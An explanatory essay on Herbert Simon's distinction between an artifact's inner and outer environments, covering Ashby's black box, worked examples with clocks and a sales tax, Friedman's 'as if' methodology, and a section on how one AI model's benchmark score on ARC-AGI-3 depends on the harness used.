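# Herbert Simon's Inner and Outer Environments: When Technology Can Be Judged from the Outside

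## What did Simon mean by the inner and outer environment of an artifact?

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the terms "inner environment" and "outer environment" to describe artifacts, which are things people have made or adapted to serve a purpose. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) defined the inner environment as the substance and organisation of the artifact itself, and the outer environment as the surroundings in which it operates. He called the artifact an interface because it is where the two meet. He argued that an observer can often predict what an artifact will do from its purpose and surroundings, while knowing very little about its inside.

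Most people who buy, approve or rely on a piece of technology never learn how it works inside. Whether they can still judge it depends on what they have to decide and what kind of knowledge they have of it from the outside.

### Origin of the idea

Simon trained in political science and administration, and later won the Nobel prize in economics and the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an online guide to his work, reports that he once explained this range of interests to a student by saying he was a monomaniac about decision-making. His idea of inner and outer environments grew out of a difficulty he met early, when he studied how people run organisations.

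In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon compared administration to play-acting. Good actors know their roles and play them, however different the roles are, and the result depends on both the play and how well they perform it. If administrators are like that, a theory of administration seems to offer only advice on how to act well. Unlike a falling stone, which could not have done otherwise, an office could have had quite different departments and rules, and in other circumstances it would have. Simon thought this contingency was a greater obstacle to a science of artificial things than the familiar worry that talk of goals mixes description with prescription. It is hard to see how anyone can make empirical claims about a system that might easily have been something else.

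Simon answered that the empirical content lies in the failures to adapt. A perfect actor shows the audience the part and nothing of the person. The "economic man" of the textbooks, who always makes the rational choice, is such an actor, because his behaviour shows what the environment demands of him and nothing about how he thinks. Real people and organisations fall short of the part, and where and how they do so is an empirical question. Simon called these shortfalls the limits of rationality.

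He then met the same problem in economics, the psychology of thinking and engineering. He stated the thesis in general form in the Karl Taylor Compton lectures, which he was invited to give at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the spring of 1968, and published the book in 1969. He enlarged it in 1981 and 1996, mostly by adding and updating other chapters, so the argument about the two environments is largely the one he gave in 1968.

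### Purpose, artifact and surroundings

Simon wanted "artificial" to mean man-made, with no negative sense, though his dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" as synonyms. Artifacts obey natural law like everything else. In his example, a ploughed field is no more and no less a part of nature than an asphalted street. He also counted corn and cattle as artifacts, since breeders shaped them. All these things are artifacts because their form serves some human aim.

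Simon describes serving a purpose as a relation among three terms: the purpose, the character of the artifact, and the environment in which it performs. His main example is a clock. Its purpose is to tell time, and its character can be described in terms of its gears and the spring, or weight and pendulum, that drives or regulates them. People tend to forget the environment. The same sundial is more useful in sunny Phoenix than in Boston, and useless during an Arctic winter. Calling something a good clock is therefore incomplete without saying where it will be used.

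Simon makes the same point with a ship's clock. Eighteenth-century navigators needed a clock that would keep time on a rolling and pitching ship accurately enough to fix the longitude, a problem that the English clockmaker John Harrison eventually solved. Such a clock needed many delicate properties, some of them irrelevant to a clock on land. Simon also gives the simpler example of a knife, whose ability to cut depends on the material of its blade and the hardness of the material being cut.

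Natural science can describe two of the three terms, the inner environment and the outer environment. A metallurgist can describe the blade, and a botanist the plank, but neither description includes the aim of cutting. That aim comes from people (which people, and by what right, is a difficult question in itself). Simon's "sciences of the artificial" study how well the inner environment suits the outer one, given the aim.

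"Interface" here means the whole artifact, seen as the meeting point of its inner and outer environments, rather than a screen or control panel. Simon stressed that the view is symmetrical, in that either environment may be the one that suits the other. A clock that is immune to buffeting will serve as a ship's chronometer, and one that isn't may still be used on the mantelpiece at home. The maker can fix a bad fit by rebuilding the inside, and the user can sometimes fix it by moving the artifact somewhere less demanding. Where the inside ends is open to dispute, but the boundary is clear enough for a clock in a case.

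### Birds, and a division that is only convenient

The scheme does not require a maker. Simon applied it to anything that can be seen as adapted to some situation, above all to living things that have evolved. A theory of the aeroplane has to explain its inner environment (the engine, for example), its outer environment (the atmosphere at different altitudes) and the relation between them (the movement of a wing through a gas). A theory of the bird has the same three parts. "Adapted system" is a useful name for any system whose behaviour has been fitted to a goal by design, selection, learning or reasoning.

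The extension shows that predicting a system's behavior from its purpose depends on the fit between the system and its task, whether an engineer or natural selection produced that fit. But Simon said that an appeal to function becomes an explanation only when one adds natural selection, or some equivalent mechanism, to account for the fit.

Simon called the division between inner and outer environment "not necessary" but "highly convenient". Natural law governs every part of an aeroplane or a bird, so a scientist can analyse either without mentioning purpose or separating inside from outside. The division is convenient because it saves work for both observers and designers. An observer who knows the goal and the surroundings can often predict behaviour with only minimal assumptions about the inside. A designer can often ignore most of the surroundings, because a good design insulates the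 mechanism from them. A ship's chronometer, for example, keeps true time despite the ship's pitching.

The qualification "often" is needed because, when the inner environment cannot do everything the task requires, some of its own properties also affect the behaviour. A feature of the inner environment that restricts the system in this way is called a limiting property, the mechanical counterpart of the administrator's limited rationality.

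### Ashby's black box

People who discuss judgement from the outside usually speak of a "black box". The standard account is by W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he traced the black-box problem to electrical engineering. An engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage or shock he likes, and output terminals, at which he may observe what happens. He must then deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby added that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

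Ashby's experimenter records the input and output at each moment in what Ashby calls a protocol, and looks for regularities in it. In one of Ashby's examples, a box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. Seventeen successive observations give sixteen transitions. The following table sorts them by input and current output, and each cell shows the output that came next.

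| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

Whenever a combination occurs more than once in the record, the same output follows each time. The experimenter can therefore treat the box as a determinate machine and predict its next output without knowing what is inside. One cell stays empty because the output g occurred only once, at the very start, with α as the input, and none of the observed transitions leads back to it. Further use of the controls will not fill that cell. Ashby concluded more generally that whatever anyone can learn from a black box, with given inputs and outputs, is a re-coding of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more".

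Black-box evaluation, in the strict sense, is Ashby's procedure of judging a system by its inputs and outputs alone. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists Ashby among Simon's influences, but Simon does not use the term "black box" in the chapter that sets out the two environments. His procedure is easy to confuse with Ashby's because neither involves looking inside the system. Ashby's experimenter assumes nothing about the box, which might have fallen from a flying saucer, and has to learn everything by trying it, whereas Simon's observer starts from the artifact's purpose and may not need to try it at all.

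### Three predictions about one clock

Suppose a pendulum clock with a plain steel rod stands on a mantelpiece in a room that stays at 18 °C. Its owner sets it to the correct time and wants to know what it will read in thirty days.

She can reason from the clock's purpose. A clock is meant to tell time, and one well suited to a level shelf that nothing shakes would show the right time, so she predicts that it will be right in thirty days. This is prediction from purpose, which means working out a system's behaviour from its goal and outer environment, on the assumption that the system is well adapted. Because she has neither opened the clock nor watched it run, she can't know whether the maker was careless.

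Or she can compare the clock with a time signal every evening for two weeks. If it loses two seconds a day, she can expect it to be a minute slow at the end of the thirty days. This is prediction from performance, which extends a record of observed inputs and outputs to new cases. It gives her a better figure than purpose did, and she can correct for the error. She still doesn't know why the clock loses time, or whether it would lose the same amount in August. Whether the regularity holds when other things change is a question about what we may call its autonomy, which two weeks at one temperature can't test.

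A clockmaker can instead predict from design, deriving the clock's behaviour from knowledge of its parts and their organisation. For small swings, the period of a pendulum is close to T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A steel rod lengthens by roughly 12 parts in a million for each degree Celsius. Because the period varies with the square root of the length, it grows by half as much, about 6 parts in a million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock loses about half a second a day for each degree of warming. If the room is ten degrees warmer in summer, the clock will lose about five seconds a day on top of the two it loses already, and after thirty days it will be about three and a half minutes slow. This method covers a case the owner never observed and identifies the rod as the limiting property. The clockmaker can also see that the clock will be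 useless at sea, since the formula assumes a support that keeps still.

Even in this example, the two seconds came from the owner's record, and the figure for steel came from someone who once heated a bar and measured it. Knowledge of a design usually rests on observations of how its parts perform. Ashby remarks that a bicycle seems to hide nothing, though nobody sees the forces between the atoms that hold its metal together. He also shows that if an investigator fully studies a number of black boxes separately and then couples them in a known pattern, the behaviour of the whole is predictable. This kind of prediction requires knowing how each part behaves and how the parts are connected, but not what is inside them.

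Knowing an artifact's design also doesn't guarantee that we can work out how it will behave. Simon's example is early time-sharing systems, which let many users work on one computer at once. The engineers who designed them had only fragments of theory about how a given design would behave under the demands of its users, and most of their predictions were startlingly wrong. They learned what the systems would do by building them and watching. When an artifact is complicated, even its designers may learn more about its behavior from watching it perform than from studying its design.

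### Enough for which decision?

Whether any of these predictions is enough depends on what someone needs to know. Ashby gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 stars. A beginner asks what the cluster will do, meaning the path of every star, but the answer would fill many volumes with tables he would then find he did not want. He probably wanted to know something like whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, which can be answered without the tables. Similarly, the officer with the bomb-sight needed to know whether a repair was likely to be worth the trouble, so that he could choose between the workshop and the scrap heap. The mechanic who then had to repair it needed to know which part had failed.

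Someone buying a clock for the mantelpiece, who does not mind if it is a minute off by the end of the month, can rely on its purpose and perhaps a week's trial. An inspector who certifies clocks for ships needs a trial that matches the conditions of use, meaning the range of situations the clock will meet in service and how often it will meet them. A fortnight in a quiet room leaves out most of what happens on a voyage. A repairer can learn from the record that the clock runs slow, but will normally have to open the case to find out why.

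Someone who wants another clock for the same shelf can use a quartz crystal and a battery. Over the temperatures of one living room, the two clocks are functionally equivalent, meaning that they do the same job over a stated range of conditions despite having different insides. But if the new clock must also go wrong in the same way in a hot summer, its maker needs to know about the steel rod in the original.

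## Where does the inside of an artifact end, and who sets its purpose?

Testing an artifact from the outside requires knowing what belongs to it and what counts as doing well. Both are obvious for a clock in a case, but they have to be decided for a business firm, a person solving a problem or a computer program. Simon gives no general rule for deciding either. He draws the line between inside and outside in different places, depending on the question he is asking.

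### Where Simon drew the line

In his chapter on economics, Simon draws the boundary of the firm "at the skin of the entrepreneur", so even the factory counts as external technology. The inside is a brain, "perhaps assisted by computers". He wants to study how someone decides how much to produce, and for that question the cost of running the machines is a given fact, like the price customers will pay. A few pages later, he compares organisations with markets and estimates that roughly eighty per cent of human economic activity in America goes on in the "internal environments" of businesses and other organisations, which puts the factory back inside. Each boundary makes sense for its own question, though it is odd to count a computer on the entrepreneur's desk as inside and a lathe on the shop floor as outside.

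In the chapters on thinking, Simon moves the boundary between inner and outer environments inside the skin. He proposes that human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour comes from their environment. But people carry enormous amounts of learned knowledge, so Simon, admitting that he is hedging his bets, counts memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts.

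A chess experiment shows why it matters whether memory counts as part of a person or part of the environment. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced twenty or more pieces almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any. When the pieces stood at random, the masters did little better than the weak players, so their advantage lay in stored knowledge of familiar patterns. A master is a more complicated system than a beginner if memory is part of the player, but if it is part of the environment, the two have much the same inside and different surroundings. The experiment fits both descriptions, so Simon's claim that people are simple depends partly on where he draws the line between a person and the environment.

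In *Lifeworld Analysis*, the artificial intelligence researchers Agre and Horswill object to how Simon and his long-time partner Allen Newell handled this boundary. They do not object to *Administrative Behavior*, in which the organisation makes up for people's limited powers. The organisation divides labour and supplies fixed procedures, so nobody has to master every task or invent the procedures. One can distinguish there what the person contributes from what the surroundings contribute.

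In their later work on problem solving, Newell and Simon described a solver's surroundings as a "task environment", the structure of choices and outcomes that a problem presents. Those choices depend on what the solver can perceive and do, so two agents in the same room with the same goal may face different task environments. Agre and Horswill find this idea useful for analysing tasks, but they object that Newell and Simon also built it into their theory of the mind's structure, and often left unclear whether problem solving happens entirely in the head or partly through interaction with the world. The ambiguity hardly matters for chess or theorem proving, where a solver can work through the moves mentally, but it does matter when actions have uncertain outcomes and the solver has to act to see what happens.

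Their hospital example shows how an evaluator could credit a person with an ability that depends on the surroundings. Nobody can see whether an object is sterile, so hospitals keep clean and dirty objects in different places. Staff assume that a tongue depressor in a paper wrapper is clean and that one in the bin is dirty. A doctor who always picks up a clean one may seem able to detect germs, when he only knows where the clean ones are kept. He might do worse in a hospital with other conventions, even though he himself hadn't changed.

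Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, argues that researchers have long appreciated the role of the environment, and gives Simon's work as the main example. This is compatible with the criticism from Agre and Horswill, who grant that Simon took the environment seriously but object to where he thought it began.

### One model, two scores

A recent test of an AI system raised the same question. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of artificial intelligence, runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. A language model needs a supporting program, called a harness, to play these games. The harness sends the model each position, collects its move and determines what earlier information the model can still see at the next turn.

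In September 2026, ARC Prize reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works on a problem before it answers.

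| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

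The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when whatever it has worked out must pass through its own written notes, so it partly measures how good Astra is at taking notes. The 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory arrangements OpenAI built for it. Neither is a score for the model alone, and nobody could obtain one, because the model cannot play without a harness.

Simon discusses a similar case with human subjects. In experiments on concept learning, people saw a series of cards and had to discover which property, such as "yellow" or "square", the experimenter had in mind. They had about four seconds per card and nothing to write on, and they needed many more cards than the most efficient strategy requires. Simon thought that anyone of normal intelligence could learn that strategy, given paper, a pencil and perhaps a minute per card. It would be hard to say whether a person's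 real ability is what they do with short-term memory alone or what they can do with aids that are usually available.

OpenAI had argued for the more generous test two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained and deploys them that way in its products, so it regards those settings as part of the normal system. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is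 a good one, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago without anyone having to decide whether to allow it.

ARC Prize now reports both figures. It keeps the Standard harness because a common interface lets it compare companies fairly, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage under those conditions. The other figure is more useful to a firm that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's service with the same features switched on.

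It is a mistake to compare two models using scores from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW reported that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the comparison without that caveat. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not name a harness in the sentence that gives the 99.9% score.

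But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own trial and reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differ, but if one model scores 38% and another nearly 100% with the same memory arrangement, that arrangement can't fully explain the higher score, which depends on both the model and the harness.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For one maze-like game, Astra built a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

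### When people are part of the system

The boundary of an artifact can be drawn widely enough to include people. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology have argued that some engineering systems include their operators and the institutions that govern them. Civil aviation can't carry passengers without pilots, controllers and the rules they follow, so a list of only its hardware would be incomplete. If a pilot misreads a display, an engineer who draws the boundary around the aeroplane will say the aeroplane worked and something in its surroundings went wrong, while someone who draws it around the whole system will say the system failed and may ask for a better display.

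Taken literally, the Delft criterion would count air as part of an aeroplane, because an aeroplane needs air to fly. A more practical rule for evaluators is to count as part of the artifact whatever will stay with it in use. A test should include a model's harness or an aircraft's trained crew if they will be deployed together, and should vary the harness or crew if buyers will supply their own. To apply this rule, evaluators still need to know how the artifact will be used.

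### Who says what it is for

Simon's account of purpose varies, as does his account of the boundary. His first chapter treats purpose as separate from the artifact and its surroundings. His chapter on economics makes the goal part of the inner environment, and in the simplest theory of the firm, the inner environment consists only of that goal. In the chapter on thinking, people's goals define the interface between the inner and outer environments. These accounts differ partly because their subjects differ, since people give a clock its goal, whereas an entrepreneur already has goals. But when the goal is inside, an observer who predicts from purpose needs at least one fact about the inside, and has to infer it or rely on someone's report.

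The fullest attempt to explain how an artifact gets its purpose also comes from Delft. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) argue that an artifact such as a screwdriver is a physical structure with a function that depends on people's intentions. Like Simon, they hold that a physical description leaves out the purpose. Their evidence is that an artifact can perform its function "well" or "badly", terms that physics does not use. A description in terms of intentions is also incomplete, because a function needs a structure that can carry it out.

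Kroes and Meijers presented a research programme and left open how the two halves connect. If the function is in the object, one must explain how it relates to anyone's thoughts. If it exists only in the heads of designers and users, it is unclear how a particular piece of steel comes to have it.

An evaluator can use the distinction without solving that puzzle. A test record describes what the physical object did, but judging whether the object succeeded requires a purpose. Suppose a spring-driven clock spends thirty days on a rocking platform and loses twenty seconds every day, give or take a fifth of a second, so that it ends up ten minutes slow. For a household that sets its clock once a month and catches trains by it, the clock has failed.

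A navigator would be happy with a clock that loses ten minutes in thirty days if he knows how much it loses each day. He finds his longitude by comparing the clock with local time, which he gets from the sun. The earth turns one degree in four minutes, so an error of four seconds puts him off by one minute of longitude, or one nautical mile at the equator. An uncorrected loss of ten minutes would put him 150 miles off, but he adds back the known daily loss, which leaves an error of at most six seconds, or a mile and a half, after thirty days. A different clock might wander unpredictably by up to half a minute and happen to finish the month exactly right. That clock would suit a household, but it could put the ship more than seven miles off during the voyage.

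The navigator succeeds partly because he corrects the clock's reading using its known rate. At sea, the artifact that tells the time includes both the clock and someone who knows its rate, so changing the purpose has also moved the artifact's boundary.

### Is function the whole of purpose?

Krist Vaesen, a philosopher at Eindhoven, accepts that artifacts have a physical and an intentional side, but he objects that the Delft group treats the intentional side as if it were all function. His example in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (2011) is a shop scale that the British firm W&T Avery introduced in 1983 and had redesigned by 1986. The new model did the same job with four main components instead of eight, and workers could add them all from above, which saved time and floor space. A shopkeeper who tested both models by weighing things would find them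 equally good, while the factory manager would think the second much better. Both judge the scale by a purpose, but only the shopkeeper's purpose, weighing things, is the scale's function.

His most striking case is the Tricho System, which a Dr Geyser developed in the 1920s to remove unwanted hair. Clients received a four-minute dose of X-rays to the face, often once a week for several months. The treatment removed the hair, so the device succeeded by the standard of its function. But it also caused skin inflammation and skin cancer, and the American authorities banned it in the 1940s.

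One reply, which Vaesen takes from the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, is that an artifact's only significant properties are those relevant to its function, such as a hammer's weight but not usually its colour. That doesn't help with the X-ray machine, since the harm it did was plainly significant. A better reply is to describe the machine's function more fully, as removing hair safely. Vaesen answers that if this fuller description applies only to modern razors, then the razor and the X-ray machine have different functions, each is good at its own, and nobody can say that one is better. Vaesen also objects that if a function includes everything an artifact must not do, its description will never end, because a shaver should also not roar like an aeroplane, electrocute its user or teleport whatever it touches.

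The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a customer doesn't need to judge each device against its maker's description. She wants the hair gone and her skin unharmed, and she can hold both devices to that standard, whatever anyone calls their function. This supports the comparison, but the standard now comes from the customer instead of the artifact.

Vaesen's second answer is harder to rebut. No tester can check for every possible harm, so someone has to choose which ones to look for. A customer who checked only for hair would have recorded a success every week. An outside observer could have found the skin damage, but the best reason to look for it early was knowing that the machine worked by X-rays.

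## When can behaviour be predicted from purpose and surroundings alone?

Simon's argument for prediction from purpose has four premises:

1. The observer knows the system's goal.
2. The system is well adapted to that goal.
3. The present surroundings lie within the range to which it is adapted.
4. In those surroundings, one behaviour serves the goal better than any other.

If all four conditions hold, the system will do whatever best serves its goal, so we can predict its behaviour without looking inside it. If any condition fails, the prediction may still come true, but the argument no longer supports it.

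### White animals in the snow

Many Arctic animals have white fur. Simon thinks an observer who knows very little biology can predict the predominant colour of the animals there by looking at the snow. She needs to know only that the animals are often hostile to one another, that they use sight to guide their behaviour, and that natural selection or some similar process has adapted them to their surroundings.

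Because the animals are hostile, hunter and prey both do better unseen, so the observer can infer that their goal is to escape notice. Colour matters because they hunt by sight. White fur would not hide an animal from an enemy that hunted by smell. The prediction fails for the musk ox, which is dark brown all year, because it doesn't survive by escaping notice. When wolves come, the adults stand together and face them. Simon's claim is only about the predominant colour, so a few dark species don't refute it. But to predict the colour of a particular species, an observer has to find out how it lives.

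The snowshoe hare of the North American forests is brown in summer and white in winter. Day length, rather than snow, sets the time of its moult, so when the snow comes late the hare is white on brown ground. Someone who knew only that the hare needs camouflage and that the ground is brown would wrongly predict a brown coat. Natural selection fitted the moult to the usual date of the snow, so the prediction fails when winter comes late.

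### A sales tax of ten

Simon's parallel example is a business firm. He writes that if we know only that a firm maximises profit, we can often predict how it will change its prices when the government puts a sales tax on its products. He gives no figures, so suppose that a single firm faces the demand P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units it can sell at that price, and that each unit costs 20 to make.

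The firm's profit is (P − 20)(100 − P). This is zero at a price of 20, where the firm earns nothing on each unit, and at 100, where nobody buys. It is largest halfway between, at 60, where the firm sells 40 units and earns 1,600. A tax of 10 per unit raises the unit cost from 20 to 30. The halfway point between 30 and 100 is 65, so a profit-maximiser raises its price by 5, half the tax.

Now suppose the manager has never heard of demand curves and always adds 40 to the unit cost. This firm also charges 60 before the tax, but it charges 70 afterwards. Another manager always charges three times the unit cost, which again gives 60 before the tax but 90 afterwards.

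| Pricing rule | Price before tax | Price after tax | Units sold after tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 60 | 65 | 35 | 1,225 |
| Add 40 to unit cost | 60 | 70 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Charge three times unit cost | 60 | 90 | 10 | 600 |

The firm that adds 40 was perfectly adapted before the tax, since 60 was the best price it could have charged. The premise about range failed. With these customers, adding 40 gives the best price only when the unit cost is 20, and the tax raised that cost. A manager who simply wants to earn 40 on every unit is right to charge 70, so one could say instead that the observer mistook the goal, but she would then have learned the goal from the behaviour she was trying to predict.

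Competition may be slow to remove such a firm. With the tax in place, profit is 1,225 − (P − 65)², so a price that is 5 too high reduces profit by only 25, or about 2 per cent. A rival that priced perfectly would gain on the firm slowly, and a lucky contract or a cheaper lease could hide the difference for years. The firm that triples its costs loses half its profit, so competition is much more likely to drive it out.

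The observer's error is much larger, because she predicted a rise of 5 and saw a rise of 10. A treasury that relied on her forecast would expect 350 in tax from this firm and collect 300. Competition acts on the firm's small loss, not on the observer's error. So firms can be close enough to the maximum to survive but too far from it for anyone to predict their prices well.

Simon gives another reason to doubt that survivors have found the best behaviour. Every hill in California is a local maximum, but only Mount Whitney is the highest point, and a walker who only goes uphill will stop at the top of whichever hill he started on. Evolution works the same way, as do firms that keep small changes when they are profitable. In Simon's example, a society choosing afresh would prefer metric measures to English ones, but a society that already uses English measures may never find the change worth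 its immediate cost. A practice's survival shows that it did better than its competitors, but a much better practice may not have been among them.

The observer also needs detailed knowledge of the surroundings. Suppose the customers are different, and a price rise of 1 per cent always loses the firm about 1.5 per cent of its sales. The most profitable price is then exactly three times the unit cost. A true maximiser in that market would go from 60 to 90, as the third firm did, and the careful manager's firm, which stopped at 65, would earn less than it could. The goal and starting price are the same in both markets, but the predicted rise is 5 in one and 30 in the other. Simon says that firms can usually only guess how their sales will vary with price, and an outside observer will seldom know more than they do. She can be fairly sure that the price will go up, but she needs the demand curve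 to predict how far.

### Friedman's defence of "as if"

Many economists have thought that none of this matters much. Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known defence of their position in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose in hand, and that whether its assumptions describe anything real is a separate and mostly irrelevant question.

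He gives the example of leaves on a tree, which grow as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible and knew the physics needed to work out where to go. Leaves do neither, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will usually be denser on the south side. An expert billiard player likewise makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, since he wouldn't be an expert if his shots came out very differently. Firms behave as if they maximised their returns because those that stray too far from this lose money and disappear.

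Friedman applies the premise of adaptation to firms and holds that competition adapts them. Simon agrees that competition and imitation shape firms. But a billiard player sees every miss immediately and clearly, whereas a firm that adds 40 earns 2 per cent less profit than it could have and cannot see the higher figure.

Friedman thought an assumption could work for one question and fail for another. He expected that treating the cigarette companies as if they were perfect competitors selling an identical product would broadly predict how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices. The same assumption would have wrongly predicted how they reacted to price control in the Second World War. Costs must have risen during the war, so perfect competitors who kept to the legal price would have produced fewer cigarettes. The companies kept to the legal price reasonably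 well but produced many more. Friedman explains that each company wanted to keep its market share and the value of its brand, and that the excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

Friedman adds that people would "doubtless" have recognised this before the event. But they could have done so only by knowing that the companies cared about their brands, which is a fact about the firms and what they want. Accurate past predictions about taxes would not have shown that the theory would fail for price control. So even if the realism of an assumption is no test of a theory, an observer may need to know where the assumption is false to know which questions she can safely use it for. Friedman himself complained that economists had neglected to find the limits within which each hypothesis works, though he blamed this partly on their preoccupation with realistic assumptions.

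### Simon's reply

Simon answered at a symposium on Friedman's methodology, held at the 1962 meetings of the American Economic Association. In his short paper, published in 1963 and later reprinted as *Testability and Approximation*, he called Friedman's position the "principle of unreality".

The theory assumes that businessmen want to maximise profit and that they can and do work out how. From these assumptions about people, it concludes that market prices settle at the levels that maximise profit. Friedman excused the false assumptions because the conclusion was successful. Simon replied that nobody can directly observe whether a price maximises profit. In the tax example, an observer who saw a price of 70 would need the whole demand curve to know that 65 would have been better. Much of the support for the conclusion therefore has to come from what is known about the people who set prices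 and how their decisions combine. Simon thought the evidence plainly showed that these people could not do the calculation.

Simon argued that a false assumption is tolerable when conditions close to the ones assumed lead to results close to the ones derived. This rule is better than Friedman's for predicting a new case, because the person making the prediction can check beforehand how close the conditions are. But she has to measure closeness in the right way. The firm that adds 40 earns very close to the maximum profit, yet its price rises by twice the predicted amount.

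Simon cites later experiments by Gode and Sunder on simulated markets with "stupid" traders. Each seller had only a minimum price to accept, and each buyer only a maximum price to pay. These markets moved towards equilibrium almost as fast as markets of traders who were rational in the textbook sense. Friedman's followers can fairly say that the markets' behaviour was predictable even though the assumption of rational traders was false. But it also means that an economist who predicts a market price correctly has learned very little about whether the traders maximise anything. Simon concludes that there is good evidence that markets balance supply and demand, but no comparable evidence that they allocate resources in the best possible way.

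The dispute continued in Simon's Nobel lecture, where he complained that Friedman and other respected economists had treated the descriptive study of decision-making as illegitimate. He noted that many of the people who pursued it came from sociology, psychology and political science.

### The ant on the beach

Simon's most famous example of behaviour that comes from the surroundings is an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, and leaves a crooked track. Simon imagines showing an unlabelled sketch of the track to a friend, who might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat sailing upwind among shoals. He attributes the track's complexity to the surface of the beach and considers the ant, "viewed as a behaving system", quite simple.

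Simon offers this as an empirical hypothesis. One could test it by building a machine about the size of an ant, with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it can't climb. If it moved much as the ant does, the hypothesis would have passed the test, however complicated a real ant's cells and molecules are.

Predicting the ant's track requires a few facts about the ant as well as its goal and the beach. An animal that could see the whole beach from above would choose an easy route at the start and never walk into a dead end. The ant does walk into dead ends, because it deals with each obstacle only when it arrives. Simon notes this short sight ("His horizons are very close"), which is a limiting property of the ant. The ant's size also matters, since a pebble is an obstacle only to something small. None of these facts concerns anatomy,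 which is why Simon can call the ant simple, but without them the premise that one behaviour is best would select the wrong route.

Simon's claim that people are simple carries this hypothesis over from the ant, though he limits the discussion to their thinking. One of the tasks he uses to support it is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5

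The only solution is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. A child or a computer that solves the puzzle will give that answer, so an observer can predict it from the task alone, but not how the solver will find it. With D given, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and a computer could try them all. A person who needed a minute for each would take about three years of forty-hour weeks.

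People do solve the puzzle, so they must be using a method other than exhaustive search. A good solver notices that D + D makes T equal to 0 and carries a 1, and then that O + E = O is possible only if E is 0 or 9. Since T is already 0, E must be 9. Simon rules out exhaustive search by assuming only that people take seconds to do a simple sum, do one sum at a time and can't store large amounts of new information instantly. These assumptions involve very little physiology, but the prediction would be wrong without them.

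### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, sharply attacked Simon's step from ants to people. Simon had said that the microscopic details of an ant's inside might not matter to its behaviour. In an essay in *Partisan Review*, Weizenbaum (1975) quoted the ant passage and charged that Simon, simply by replacing "ant" with "man", had turned this into "the irrelevancy of the whole man's inner environment to his behavior".

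Simon thought only the details of cells and molecules were irrelevant, and he expected human behaviour to reveal a few limiting properties of the machinery of thought. Weizenbaum quotes him as believing that the hypothesis holds "even for the whole man", and ends the quotation there. In the chapter "The Psychology of Thinking", in an earlier edition of his book, Simon goes on to say in the same sentence that it may be more prudent to analyse only cognition. He concedes in a footnote that emotion, motivation and some aspects of perception seem to require more physiological detail. He left this concession out of the 1996 edition.

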